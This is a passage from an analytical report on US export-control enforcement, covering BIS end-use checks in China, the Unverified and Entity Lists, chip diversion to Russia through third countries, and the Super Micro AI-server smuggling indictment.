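Golden Sentry is easier to enforce than checks on chips because the buyer is a government that accepts monitoring as a term of the sale. For some of the most sensitive weapons, such as Stinger missiles, American officials count the stock by serial number. Inspectors also learn more from counting missiles than from counting chips, because a missile still sealed in its container has not been fired, but finding a chip in its rack does not show who has used it.

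Germany has inspected some weapons after delivery since the second half of the 2010s. Its program concentrates on small arms and other weapons sold to government buyers outside the EU and NATO. Before Germany grants an export license, the buyer's government signs an end-use certificate agreeing to on-site inspection. If it later refuses an inspection, it breaks that agreement and risks being denied future German licenses.

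The German program is much narrower than the American one. It covers weapons, sold mostly to armies and police forces. BIS has to check thousands of private companies whose governments had no part in the sale. It can make a company's consent to a check a condition of the license, as in the Malaysian example, but the company can't promise that its government will let the officer in.

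## Checks inside China and the consent they need

A BIS special agent can make arrests, execute warrants and seize goods in the United States. But the agent may not conduct an investigation during an end-use check abroad, according to *Export Controls* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. As a foreign official, an officer who wants to see a server in Shanghai can go only where the company and the Chinese government permit.

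Of the four places GAO compared in 2003, China controlled end-use checks most strictly. BIS had to follow protocols for arranging and carrying out verifications there, and Commerce Department officials told GAO that the Chinese government limited the number each year. Neither Russia nor Hong Kong required the United States to announce a check, although some Russian state bodies wanted to clear visits in advance. India had denied access to some sites, but in May 2003 it let agents into every facility they asked to see.

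### The 2004 understanding

American checks in China began after President Clinton's summit in Beijing in June 1998. By October 2000 BIS's predecessor agency had completed 100 checks, or roughly 43 a year, and the Commerce Department presented the total as a sign of good cooperation. A few years later American officials described the period less favorably. According to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), China had for years frustrated the teams that came to check whether computers and other goods had gone to military users.

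In April 2004 the Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce agreed on an "End-Use Visit Understanding", which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) later described as an exchange of letters. The text is secret, but the official summary, *JCCT Outcomes and Signing Descriptions* (2004), mentions procedures for visits and a way for the two sides to consult when problems arise. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) reports that the understanding raised the number of checks China would allow.

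One part of the arrangement appeared in the EAR. Exporters of certain licensed goods worth more than $50,000 had to obtain an End-User Statement from the Chinese ministry. This requirement was meant to make later checks easier, but it also meant that the ministry knew about the sale and could guess which companies the Americans might ask to visit.

Kenneth Juster, who then headed BIS, told reporters in October 2004 that his teams were making visits on the agreed schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversions. The lack of findings is weak evidence that nobody was diverting goods, because a company that knows the schedule has time to prepare.

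Officers also need the technical knowledge to judge the equipment they inspect. In February 2003, Defense and Commerce engineers spent a day learning about a shipment of chipmaking tools and how to tell whether the buyer was keeping to the license. They then examined the equipment in China and concluded that the buyer had complied. Few ordinary agents could have done this, since more than three-quarters of those who answered GAO's survey had received no training in electronics.

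### Who can say yes

In October 2007 the Chinese ministry announced that Chinese organizations could not host foreign officials for interviews or investigations about export controls without its permission. A Chinese company therefore cannot agree on its own to show an American officer its machines.

BIS ran into this problem almost at once. In June 2007 it had introduced the Validated End-User program, which let pre-screened Chinese companies receive certain goods, including chipmaking equipment, without a license for each sale. One of the first companies it approved was SMIC, a chipmaker it later put on the Entity List. In return, the companies agreed to open their records and accept on-site reviews by American officials.

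The ministry replied that the two governments had not agreed on terms for such reviews. It wanted BIS to use the 2004 understanding or negotiate a new one, and the Chinese government asked BIS to stop approving companies until they had settled the matter. BIS chose the 2004 understanding as a stopgap. Companies in the program, which was designed to reduce paperwork, then had to get End-User Statements from the ministry, and some of their suppliers kept using existing licenses to avoid the trouble. By September 2008 BIS had requested one on-site review, which both sides agreed to postpone. BIS's own officer in Beijing told GAO that it was unclear how the reviews would work.

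GAO recommended that the Commerce Department suspend the program in China until it had an agreement that covered the reviews. The department refused, saying the 2004 understanding already provided a framework for every export control inspection in China. That may have been formally correct, but under the framework the ministry still decided when a visit took place.

### What the Unverified List does

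BIS puts a foreign company on the Unverified List when, for reasons outside the US government's control, it cannot confirm through a check that the company is a legitimate and reliable recipient. Under its rule of October 7, 2022, this can happen, for example, when officers cannot find the company, the host government does not schedule the check, or the company can neither show the goods nor document them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

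Sellers to a listed company cannot use license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain controlled goods without applying for a license. For goods that need no license, the seller must first obtain a "UVL statement" from the company and keep it on file. According to *New BIS Policy Cracks Down on Uncooperative Foreign Governments* (Edwards, 2022), the statement names the company, gives the end user's address, declares the final use and user, and commits the company not to use or pass on the goods in ways the EAR forbid. The seller must also file an electronic export record for every physical shipment subject to the EAR.

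Placing a buyer on the Unverified List does not ban sales to it. A Chinese buyer needs a license for an H200 whether or not it is listed, so listing adds little to the formal requirements for that chip. Listing matters more to a university or factory that buys ordinary laboratory equipment under license exceptions, and to any company whose suppliers would rather drop a listed customer than collect statements from it.

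Companies can get off the Unverified List fairly easily. They apply and show that they are what they claim to be, and a single BIS official, the deputy assistant secretary for export enforcement, decides. The Entity List is much harder to leave. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

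### Sixty days, then sixty more

The October 2022 rule connected the two lists. It made a host government's "sustained lack of cooperation" with end-use checks a reason for putting a company on the Entity List, even if the company itself had done nothing wrong. On the same day Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of enforcement, issued a memorandum that set deadlines. Axelrod (2023) described them to the Senate Banking Committee, and Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* gives the details:

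1. BIS asks a government for a check. If BIS has not been able to conduct it within 60 days, it begins the process of putting the company on the Unverified List.
2. If another 60 days pass after the listing and the government is still preventing the check, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

A company could thus go from no listing to the Entity List in a little over four months, though the committee would still have to vote to add it. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second period began on the day of the memorandum and ended on December 6, 2022.

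BIS added 31 Chinese organizations to the Unverified List that day, including Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a leading Chinese maker of memory chips, ShanghaiTech University and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. BIS did not disclose which ones it had listed because of the Chinese government's conduct. Akin Gump's lawyers pointed out that this left it unclear which companies faced the second deadline. As a result, a listed company can't easily tell whether it should lobby its own government or find missing records such as invoices.

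### Companies that left the list

The October rule also removed nine Chinese parties, including the drug manufacturer Wuxi Biologics, because BIS had verified them. Seven of the nine had been on the list only since February 2022, when BIS added 33 Chinese parties (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Exports Restricted to 33 Chinese Entities Now on Unverified List*).

These removals complicate BIS's account of what happened next. Axelrod later told senators that China had not scheduled a single check in more than two years before the new policy. Yet BIS had satisfied itself about seven companies between February and October 2022. It may have relied on evidence the companies supplied, or Axelrod may have left some visits out of his count. Either way, some companies cleared their names before the memorandum existed, when they faced only the Unverified List.

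After the memorandum, Chinese organizations tried harder to get checked. Pan's *Tech war*, a report for the *South China Morning Post*, described them asking BIS officials at the US embassy in Beijing for checks, and a BIS official preparing to visit Wuhan. On December 16, ten days after the December deadline, BIS removed 26 Chinese parties from the list following successful checks (Li, 2023). Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, put the count at 25 of 28, according to David Shepardson of Reuters. BIS removed another 27 in August 2023 (Caixin, *U.S. Eases Export Restrictions on 27 Chinese Entities*, 2023).

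BIS instead put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, over concern that it could pass American technology to Huawei and Hikvision, which were already listed. Its case is therefore weak evidence of whether BIS would move a Chinese company from the Unverified List to the Entity List purely because Beijing had blocked a check.

BIS did carry out the threat against Russia, and by January 2024 it had moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). Twenty years earlier, American agents could visit Russian companies without telling the Russian government, while China restricted their visits.

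### Why the number rose in 2023

The June 2026 audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general gives yearly counts of post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong. Fiscal years run from October to September, so fiscal 2023 began six days before the new policy.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | about 18,600 |
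| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | about 10,300 |

The number of completed checks in China nearly quadrupled between 2022 and 2023, and BIS officials credited their policy for the increase. Axelrod told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that BIS had completed more than 90 checks in China in seven months (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China*, 2023).

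The pandemic is another possible explanation for the two years without checks, which fell entirely within China's Covid restrictions, when few foreigners could travel freely in the country. The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) reported that Axelrod himself dated the improvement from the end of the lockdowns.

The order of events suggests that the policy caused the restart. China gave up most of its Covid restrictions in December 2022 and reopened its borders in January 2023. By then BIS had already completed enough checks to clear more than two dozen companies, under some of the same conditions that had supposedly made checks impossible. Chinese companies had also called the embassy in November, before the reopening.

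The size of the rise is harder to explain. Two years of blocked requests would have left BIS with a backlog, and clearing it would have produced a temporary surge whatever ended the blockage. The monthly pace seems to have fallen. BIS completed about 13 checks a month in the seven months before the Senate hearing, and its total of a little over 130 by the policy's first anniversary implies about 9 a month after the hearing. The 2024 total was 27 percent below the 2023 peak but still more than double the 2020 figure, which also suggests a backlog on top of a lasting increase. Either the policy or the end of the pandemic could have produced a lasting increase.

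The audit's figures start in October 2019, so they allow little comparison with the years before the pandemic. GAO knew how many checks BIS had made in China in an earlier period, but in 2008 the Commerce Department stopped it from publishing the number, arguing that smugglers could use it.

The counts are also an imperfect measure of access because they cover every verification BIS approved, whether or not China let it happen, and include Hong Kong. This is probably how BIS could approve 230 verifications in fiscal 2020 to 2022 while Beijing was scheduling almost none. Some were presumably in Hong Kong, and officers may have closed others as unverified, the rating for a check they can't complete. BIS also has less reason to ask for a check when it expects a refusal, so the low figures for those years may reflect its expectations as well as China's conduct.

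The Russian case helps show when the threat works. Russian companies faced the same two deadlines, but they had already lost most of their legal access to American goods, so they had little more to lose from being put on the Entity List. Chinese companies still had a lot of American trade to lose in late 2022, and their government cared about keeping it. If that is why the policy worked in China, each new restriction on what Chinese companies can buy also gives their government less reason to let inspectors in.

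There is too little evidence to estimate how much of the rise the policy caused, but the policy very likely restarted the visits sooner than the reopening alone would have.

### Checks that BIS approved and then lost track of

Even with more access, BIS left some of its work unfinished. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that 99 of the 642 verifications in the table were still open in the case-management system, including the 23 that nobody had carried out. Those 23 covered goods worth about $1.75 million. The public version of the audit conceals what the goods were but lists their value by category. Three categories, with seven verifications between them, accounted for about 81 percent of that value. The largest, with two verifications, covered $664,000.

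Auditors blamed these 23 failures on weak supervision at BIS, not on Chinese obstruction. After the auditors pointed out the missing checks, BIS flagged the Chinese companies for extra scrutiny before any future exports.

BIS had closed the other 76 checks late or not at all, although officers had visited most of the companies. Half had been open for more than a year, and eight for two years or more. In 13 checks, the result was unfavorable or unverified and specialists had not put the Chinese party on BIS's internal Watch List. In five, they had not opened the investigative lead that BIS's guidance requires. Until specialists completed those records, a licensing officer screening a new application could have missed the earlier unfavorable or unverified result. BIS has since added the 13 parties to the Watch List, opened leads on them, or both.

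In May 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, accepted both of the auditors' recommendations but rejected their conclusion that BIS had done too little to enforce the controls on China and Hong Kong. He argued that checks are only one part of enforcement, and blamed the previous administration for weaknesses that he said the current one was fixing.

Kessler's objection to the wording is fair, because an audit of one program can't show that BIS's investigations or licensing are inadequate. The auditors' reply that end-use checks are BIS's main way of verifying that goods have not been diverted is also fair, and it makes 23 forgotten visits harder to excuse. Blaming the previous administration fits most of the audited period, since about three quarters of the five years fell under President Biden. It does not explain why BIS managers learned of the problem only from an audit that ran until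 February 2026.

### Beijing's terms

China's actions since 2004 suggest that it accepts American visits arranged between the two governments, but does not think Chinese companies themselves owe American regulators access. The 2007 announcement put this position into practice, as did the ministry's demand for new terms before it would accept on-site reviews of validated companies.

When BIS added companies to the Unverified List in February 2022, the ministry accused the United States of seriously damaging the international trade order. When BIS removed 27 companies in August 2023, the ministry called the decision good for normal trade. A foreign ministry spokesperson said it showed that the countries could settle specific concerns "through communication based on mutual respect", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Applauds US Decision to Drop Companies From Unverified List* (2023).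 BIS described the removals as proof that its deadlines worked.

### When access becomes something to trade

A critic can object that a government whose consent is necessary will use it as leverage. The ministry can slow visits down when it dislikes an American tariff or sanction, and speed them up when it wants something. It can also favor certain companies by scheduling their checks first. What BIS can learn about compliance would then depend on Chinese trade policy.

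In 2008 the Chinese government asked BIS not to approve any new companies until the two sides had agreed on terms for reviews. The United States has also linked licensing to access. Juster explained in 2004 that BIS could be more flexible about licenses for countries that allowed checks, but not for those that refused. In 2006, both governments said full use of the 2004 understanding was essential to high-technology trade between them.

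This kind of exchange is defensible when the concession is connected to the inspections. A country that lets officers confirm where goods went has reduced the risk of selling to it, which justifies a more generous licensing policy. The exchange is harder to defend when the concession is unrelated to the inspections, such as the removal of a tariff, or when BIS softens a bad finding to avoid losing access for the next visit. The public record of checks in China is too thin to show whether either has happened. For example, the audit doesn't give the overall share of the 642 verifications that had bad results.

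A different complaint about the 2022 policy is that it punishes companies to put pressure on their government. Paul Hastings' *New U.S. Semiconductor Technology Controls Impose Strict Burdens* notes that BIS can now put a company on the Entity List purely because of what its home government did, and that such a listing is harder to challenge because the company may not control the facts behind it. In the rule, BIS argues that the risk of diversion is the same whoever prevents the check.

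That answer justifies more caution with the company's orders. It is a weaker reason to put the company on the Entity List, because removal requires a unanimous vote. An honest company could stay on the list even after Beijing stops blocking its inspection. BIS could reduce the unfairness without weakening the pressure by telling companies why they are listed and promising to remove those that later pass a check.

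### Access in 2026

The policy still formally applies. The July 2026 version of the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* warns that if BIS cannot verify a company, or someone prevents the check, the company may face closer review of license applications or be placed on either list.

It is less clear how often officers are getting in now. The audit's counts stop in September 2024, the month Axelrod praised China's cooperation. During the trade negotiations of late 2025, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule. The Chinese ministry may reasonably doubt that an agency making that concession would also move dozens of Chinese companies to the Entity List over missed checks. If it does, the 60-day deadlines have lost some of their force, though they remain in place.

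For advanced chips, BIS has a more direct form of pressure. Since January 2026 it has considered H200 sales to China case by case, so a buyer that wants a second shipment needs BIS's approval again. BIS can refuse that license without a committee vote to list the company or a 120-day wait. But if the ministry blocks a visit after the first shipment has arrived, BIS can stop the next order and still not know where the first chips are.

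## Diversion to Russia through third countries

BIS already refuses almost every sale to Russia, so it can't pressure Russian companies by holding back their next order. American chips still reach Russian weapons, mostly through companies in other countries. American officers can visit many of those companies, so checks meant to keep goods out of Russia usually take place in countries such as Turkey or the United Arab Emirates.

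### How a lawful sale ends in Russia

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General defines transshipment as the transfer of goods from their country of origin to their destination through an intermediate country. Most transshipment is legal, and large ports such as Hong Kong and Dubai depend on it. It becomes diversion when the goods go to a user or place, or are used for a purpose, that BIS did not authorize.

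Suppose an American company sells 10,000 power-management chips to a distributor in Istanbul. The chips are too simple to need a license for Turkey. The distributor sells them to a trading company in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, which ships them to an electronics firm in Moscow. The shipment to Moscow needed a license, which BIS would have refused. But the first sale did not need one, so BIS had no application to review and no reason to do a pre-license check. An officer can first look for the chips at the distributor's warehouse.

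The officer learns little from an empty shelf there, because a distributor is supposed to sell its stock. The officer has to ask for the resale invoices and work out whether the company in Bishkek is genuine. Cheap chips also tend to carry batch codes instead of individual serial numbers, so the officer can't match them to a packing list the way the officer in the Malaysian example matched servers.

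Because BIS denies licenses for nearly all exports to Russia, there are few recent deliveries there to verify. Its specialists therefore look for shipments to other countries that seem likely to be sent on to Russia or Belarus. By 2024 BIS had officers in nine places abroad. Researchers have listed five of these places (Hong Kong, mainland China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Finland) as ones where companies have passed semiconductors on to Russia.

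### Whether officers still visit Russia

BIS probably made few checks inside Russia after February 2022, and perhaps none. The best evidence is from December 2022, when BIS moved nine Russian parties from the Unverified List to the Entity List. They included Tavrida Microelectronics and a Far Eastern branch of Rosmorport, the state seaport enterprise. In the Federal Register rule *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022), BIS cited "long-term (60 days or greater) prevention" of a successful check, which it blamed on the Russian government's failure to schedule visits.

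That rule covers nine parties and does not rule out visits to other companies. According to the May 2026 audit, BIS told the auditors that it had stepped up enforcement, including the selection of checks for officers "conducting inspections in Russia and Belarus". The auditors did not validate this account, and the rest of the audit describes a search for goods moving through third countries, so BIS may have meant inspections related to Russia rather than inspections there.

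The loss of access matters most for goods that Russian companies bought legally before the invasion. A machine tool that a civilian factory imported in 2021 may now be making missile parts, and an officer in Istanbul has no way to find out.

### What the weapons contain

Investigators in Ukraine take apart captured drones and missile wreckage to identify who made the parts. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, examined 27 Russian military systems for its 2022 report *Silicon Lifeline*. It found at least 450 different foreign-made components, most of them from American companies. US export controls covered only about 80 of the components.

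Most of these parts are ordinary. Senate investigators focused on AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments because their products kept turning up in Russian weapons. Analog Devices and Texas Instruments are best known for chips that convert signals, amplify them or regulate power, which are also used in cars and factory equipment. A cruise missile needs chips to read its sensors and steer, but it doesn't need an AI chip like the H200. Limits on the total processing performance of AI chips therefore do almost nothing to keep these parts out of weapons.

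Investigators must be able to date a recovered part before it can be strong evidence that controls failed. A chip made in 2019 may have come from a stockpile or an old appliance, but a chip made after February 2022 must have reached Russia after the new controls began. Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons and their parts, published a study of such post-invasion components in 2023. The marking on a chip usually identifies only its maker and batch. To learn who sold it to Russia, investigators need sales records from every company that handled it, and the last company has a strong reason to withhold them.

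### The Common High Priority List

Many of the parts were not on the Commerce Control List, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to identify them another way. In February 2023, after Russia had used Iranian drones in Ukraine, BIS listed low-technology goods, including some semiconductors, that need a license to be sent to Iran or Russia. According to its *FY 2023 Annual Report*, BIS identified the goods by six-digit customs code so that it could track and analyze exports.

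The United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom then agreed on a shared version, which in July 2023 covered 38 items that Russia was seeking for its weapons programs, such as certain electronics and machinery. By February 2024 the list had grown to 50 items and become known as the Common High Priority List. Its top tier consists of four customs codes, all for integrated circuits.

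Customs codes are practical because almost every country uses the same ones. A Kazakh or Turkish customs official can apply a six-digit code from the shipping papers, but could hardly calculate a chip's performance density. The codes are broad, so a microcontroller for a washing machine and an unmounted AI processor can fall under the same one. A dishonest shipper can also write down a different code. A rise in trade under a priority code therefore gives BIS a reason to look more closely at the buyers, but BIS can't tell from the rise alone which of them are supplying weapons factories.

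### AI servers from India

Some AI hardware has also reached Russia, and the best-documented case involves an Indian drug company. Bloomberg News reported in October 2024, based on trade records, that Shreya Life Sciences of Mumbai had shipped 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia between April and August of that year.

Each server of this type can hold eight AI processors, so fully equipped servers would have contained nearly 8,900 chips in total. The average price of about $270,000 suggests that the servers contained at least some processors. BIS had left India and other closer partners out of the 2023 extension, so an ordinary sale to an Indian company needed no license, but shipping the servers on to Russia required one. The United States sanctioned Shreya at the end of October.

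The case shows that a company with no obvious need for AI servers could send hundreds of them to Russia without any seller or official stopping it. It does not show that Russia uses AI servers in its weapons, because the trade records cover only shipments and declared values. The buyers may have wanted the servers for banks or search engines.

### Routes in the customs and bank records

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022. Researchers and BIS now rely on commercial datasets of Russian import records and on other countries' export figures. The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, concluded from such data that the controls at first reduced Russia's imports of the most critical battlefield goods, but that these imports had largely returned to pre-war levels by the end of 2023.

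*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report on BIS's enforcement by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites that finding. The staff also obtained export data from the four chipmakers, whose combined exports to Armenia and Georgia nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022. In 2023 their exports to Armenia were nearly 12 times the 2021 level.

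A twelvefold rise in a small country is very suspicious, but it is an imprecise measure of diversion. If Armenia bought few of these chips in 2021, a modest increase in spending could account for the rise. Russian technology companies and engineers also moved to Armenia and Georgia after the invasion, which would have raised legitimate demand somewhat. Trade figures can also understate diversion, because goods declared for Kazakhstan but unloaded in Russia on the way appear as exports to Kazakhstan.

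Bank records are another source of evidence on these routes, because American banks report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In September 2023, Export Compliance Daily (2023) published FinCEN's count of the countries mentioned in reports on export control evasion. Apart from the United States and Russia, the most frequently mentioned places were China (130 mentions), Hong Kong (126), Turkey (49) and the United Arab Emirates (43). One lead concerned a network of Chinese and Hong Kong companies that may have been supporting the Russian military and that received most of its payments through intermediaries in China.

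These counts depend heavily on which routes banks watch. BIS and FinCEN had been sending banks alerts about Russian evasion since 2022, and a bank warned about a particular route will file more reports on it. Still, the bank reports and the trade data both point to China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, and an error in the customs codes would not explain why banks suspected the same places.

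### Where BIS sent its officers

BIS told the subcommittee that it made 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion across 48 countries in fiscal 2022 and 2023, including five in Armenia and none in Georgia.

The subcommittee blames BIS's budget. Neither country hosts an export control officer, and BIS can send a Sentinel team to countries outside every officer's area only once every two or three years. A trading company set up to evade controls can open and close in less time. Sentinel teams made about a fifth of the 1,304 checks, and nine of the 48 countries were outside every officer's area.

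Lack of money can explain why BIS did not make more checks, but it explains less about how BIS divided them. A Sentinel team usually completes 25 to 30 checks a week. One extra week in Armenia would have raised the number there from 5 to between 30 and 35 and reduced checks elsewhere by about 2 percent. BIS may have had good reasons for its choice, since a 12-fold rise in Armenia could still involve far fewer chips than ordinary trade through Hong Kong. However, the auditors found that none of the specialists who chose the checks had done a risk assessment, so BIS would have had trouble showing that it had weighed one place against the other.

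The specialists also differed in how far back they searched. One searched shipments from the previous 12 months, while another went back as much as five years. A five-year search in late 2023 would have reached back to 2018, long before the invasion. That could help to identify an established procurement network, but it is a slow way to find a new company. When auditors asked the specialists how they worked, most did not mention BIS's targeting guidelines, and one was not familiar with them.

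### Ratings in the Russia audit

The inspector general's auditors counted far fewer Russia-related checks than BIS had reported to the Senate. BIS's case-management system listed 2,988 checks for the same two fiscal years, of which BIS had marked 676 as primarily relating to Russia or Belarus. The Senate figure may also have included checks where diversion to Russia was one of several concerns. Ratings are available only for the 676.

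| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both years | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 |
| Share of total | 80.5% | 5.6% | 13.9% | 100% |

The number of Russia-related checks nearly tripled from fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2023, partly because almost five months of fiscal 2022 came before the invasion. In fiscal 2023 they made up about a third of the more than 1,500 checks that BIS completed worldwide. The share with unfavorable results rose from about 1 percent to about 7 percent, possibly because specialists became better at choosing suspicious companies or because there was more diversion to find.

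### What "almost 20 percent" means

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, wrote to the auditors in March 2026 that almost 20 percent of these checks had been "non-favorable", and that this showed they were effective. His figure includes 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified results, which together make up 19.5 percent of the 676 checks. But officers could not complete the unverified checks, which were 71 percent of the non-favorable total. They found signs of a violation in 5.6 percent of all checks.

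An unverified result can still be a useful lead. One company was supposed to be the final recipient of goods in Hong Kong, but it did not respond to BIS and had no premises there. That is probably a better lead than many unfavorable ratings, since an honest company may get one by carelessly breaking a license condition. Other results may be unverified because the host government would not arrange a visit, and the auditors did not report how many of the 94 fell into each group.

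BIS's average for all checks also weakens the claim. In June 2024 Kevin Kurland, then a senior BIS enforcement official, told Senate staff that about 25 percent of all checks end as unfavorable or unverified. If specialists were good at picking out likely Russian diversion, the checks for it should have produced bad results at a higher rate than that, but the rate was lower. The comparison is rough because the staff did not say which years the average covered.

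None of these percentages measures how much diversion there is. Specialists choose suspicious shipments to check, so the rate among the rest is presumably lower. But a favorable rating may only mean that the goods were there on the day of the check, or that a forged resale invoice looked convincing.

### Missing papers

The auditors examined 157 of the 676 checks in detail. In 111 of them (71 percent), specialists had not put the shipping records or the officer's evidence into the case-management system. When the auditors asked, specialists produced further documents for 79 of the 111.

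The 71 percent figure does not apply to all 676 checks. The auditors reviewed every unfavorable and unverified check but only 25 of the 544 favorable ones, and chose those 25 by judgment instead of at random. Gaps in the files on bad results do the most damage, though, because BIS may need to defend those results in a case against the company.

The auditors gave the favorable ratings much less scrutiny, reviewing so few that the 80.5 percent favorable rate depends almost entirely on BIS's own judgment.

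### Follow-up after a bad result

Specialists must add the parties to the internal Watch List after an unverified check, but they did so promptly in only 26 of the 94 cases. In 53 cases they took at least two months, and in 23 of those more than a year. In the remaining 15 cases the parties were still not on the list when auditors reviewed the records. Specialists added 19 parties only after the auditors asked about them.

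The worst delays followed checks from fiscal 2022. Specialists listed only 4 of those 29 parties promptly and took more than a year to list 18. BIS plausibly blamed the workload at the height of the new sanctions, and its record improved the next year. But adding a name to a list takes much less work than visiting a company abroad, and by delaying, BIS failed to use what officers had learned on visits it had already paid for.

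The public Unverified List matters more for diversion to Russia than the Watch List because it also affects sales that need no license, such as the sale to the distributor in Istanbul.

BIS nominated none of the 29 unverified parties from fiscal 2022 to the public list, and only 8 of the 65 from fiscal 2023. Its guidance leaves nomination to the specialist's judgment, so most of these omissions broke no rule. But specialists admitted that they should have nominated the parties in 19 cases. The Hong Kong company without premises was not nominated, although the officer had recommended listing it. Supervisors blamed staff turnover.

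Follow-up was better after the 38 unfavorable checks. Specialists had to open an investigative lead for each and did so for 31. It is unknown whether the leads produced penalties. BIS opened 290 cases on exports to Russia and Belarus during the audited period and had closed 7. Such cases usually take four or five years, so the auditors dropped their plan to assess how BIS pursued violators.

BIS accepted four of the auditors' six recommendations, including controls to ensure follow-up and written procedures for choosing which checks to conduct. It rejected a study of the cost of automated targeting tools as redundant because it was already working on them as money allowed. It also refused to work out how many checks it needs.

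### Letters to sellers and manufacturers

BIS can reach more companies than its officers can visit. In fiscal 2023 its agents contacted 324 parties with a history of exporting to Russia, and it began sending American companies "red flag" letters naming customers that supplied Russia with US goods. A company that ships to a named customer after receiving such a letter will struggle to argue that it did not know of the risk.

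BIS later went further with manufacturers and distributors whose products kept appearing in missiles and drones recovered in Ukraine. It identified suppliers from Russian import data and asked the companies to voluntarily stop shipping to them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It also encouraged exporters to buy the data and use it to screen their own customers.

This approach suits ordinary chips because a manufacturer can refuse a customer at once, even if BIS lacks the evidence for a public listing. But the data identify only companies that have already shipped to Russia, so the owner of a blocked trading company can register a new one with no record. Voluntary requests also depend on the manufacturer's cooperation. Senate investigators reported that none of the four chipmakers' compliance programs fully met BIS's recommended practices as of September 2024, and that BIS had not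 reviewed any of the four since the invasion.

### Adding middlemen to the Entity List

BIS can also add a middleman to the Entity List, which makes its purchases illegal without a license. In fiscal 2023 it added 465 entries, 296 of them for supporting Russia's military or defense industry. Those entries covered companies in China, Iran and elsewhere as well as in Russia. BIS told the auditors that it had added more than 815 parties for aiding the Russian war effort, but the auditors did not validate the figure.

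In December 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) added 42 parties in a single rule, under 44 entries because two were listed in two countries each. Twenty-eight entries were for Russia and nine were for European Union countries (four in Cyprus, three in Belgium, and one each in Germany and the Netherlands). Armenia had three, and Kazakhstan, China, Belarus and the United Arab Emirates had one each.

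The European entries show that transit companies can also be outside Central Asia and the Gulf. Matthew Axelrod, then head of enforcement at the Bureau of Industry and Security, attributed the listings to the bureau's criminal investigations, end-use checks and data analysis, without saying how many came from each. End-use checks have also led to public warnings about transit countries. A later rule added two companies in Turkey and one each in Cyprus, Kyrgyzstan and the United Arab Emirates to the Unverified List.

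### The European Union's no-re-export clause

The United States claims authority over many goods wherever they go, but the EU mostly regulates its own companies, so it has tried to reach foreign buyers through contracts. Since March 20, 2024, Article 12g of the EU's sanctions regulation on Russia has required exporters of certain goods, including the common high priority items, aviation parts and firearms, to prohibit re-export to Russia in their sales contracts. Sales to close partners, such as the United States and Japan, are exempt.

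The contract must also contain adequate remedies, such as a penalty or the right to cancel, and the exporter must tell its national authority if it learns that the buyer has broken the clause. If a suspicious customer will not sign, an honest exporter has a simple reason to refuse the sale.

A dishonest buyer can sign a promise not to re-export to Russia and then break it. To enforce the promise, the exporter has to find out and be willing to sue its own customer, perhaps in a country whose courts see nothing wrong with selling to Russia. Under the European Commission's model wording, the buyer also agrees to use its best efforts to stop later resellers from sending the goods there. But if a German company sells chips to a distributor in Istanbul, its contract is only with the distributor, so it has no claim against a trading company in Bishkek that ships them to Moscow.

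## Diversion of AI chips to China through third countries

American prosecutors allege that a single network sold billions of dollars' worth of AI servers to a Southeast Asian front company, sent huge quantities of them on to China, and prepared a warehouse to deceive inspectors. The network allegedly did this even though AI servers should be much easier to trace than the cheap chips that reach Russia. Each server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, has its own serial number, and is useful only in a building with plenty of power and cooling.

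Southeast Asia suited such schemes because, until November 2026, a locally owned company in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand could generally buy advanced chips without a license, and therefore without a pre-license check.

### The Super Micro indictment

Super Micro Computer, a California company, builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside contractor. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to break export control law, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Sun has pleaded guilty and Liaw not guilty. Chang was still a fugitive when Sun entered his plea.

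According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro often assembled these servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a license to export the servers to China.

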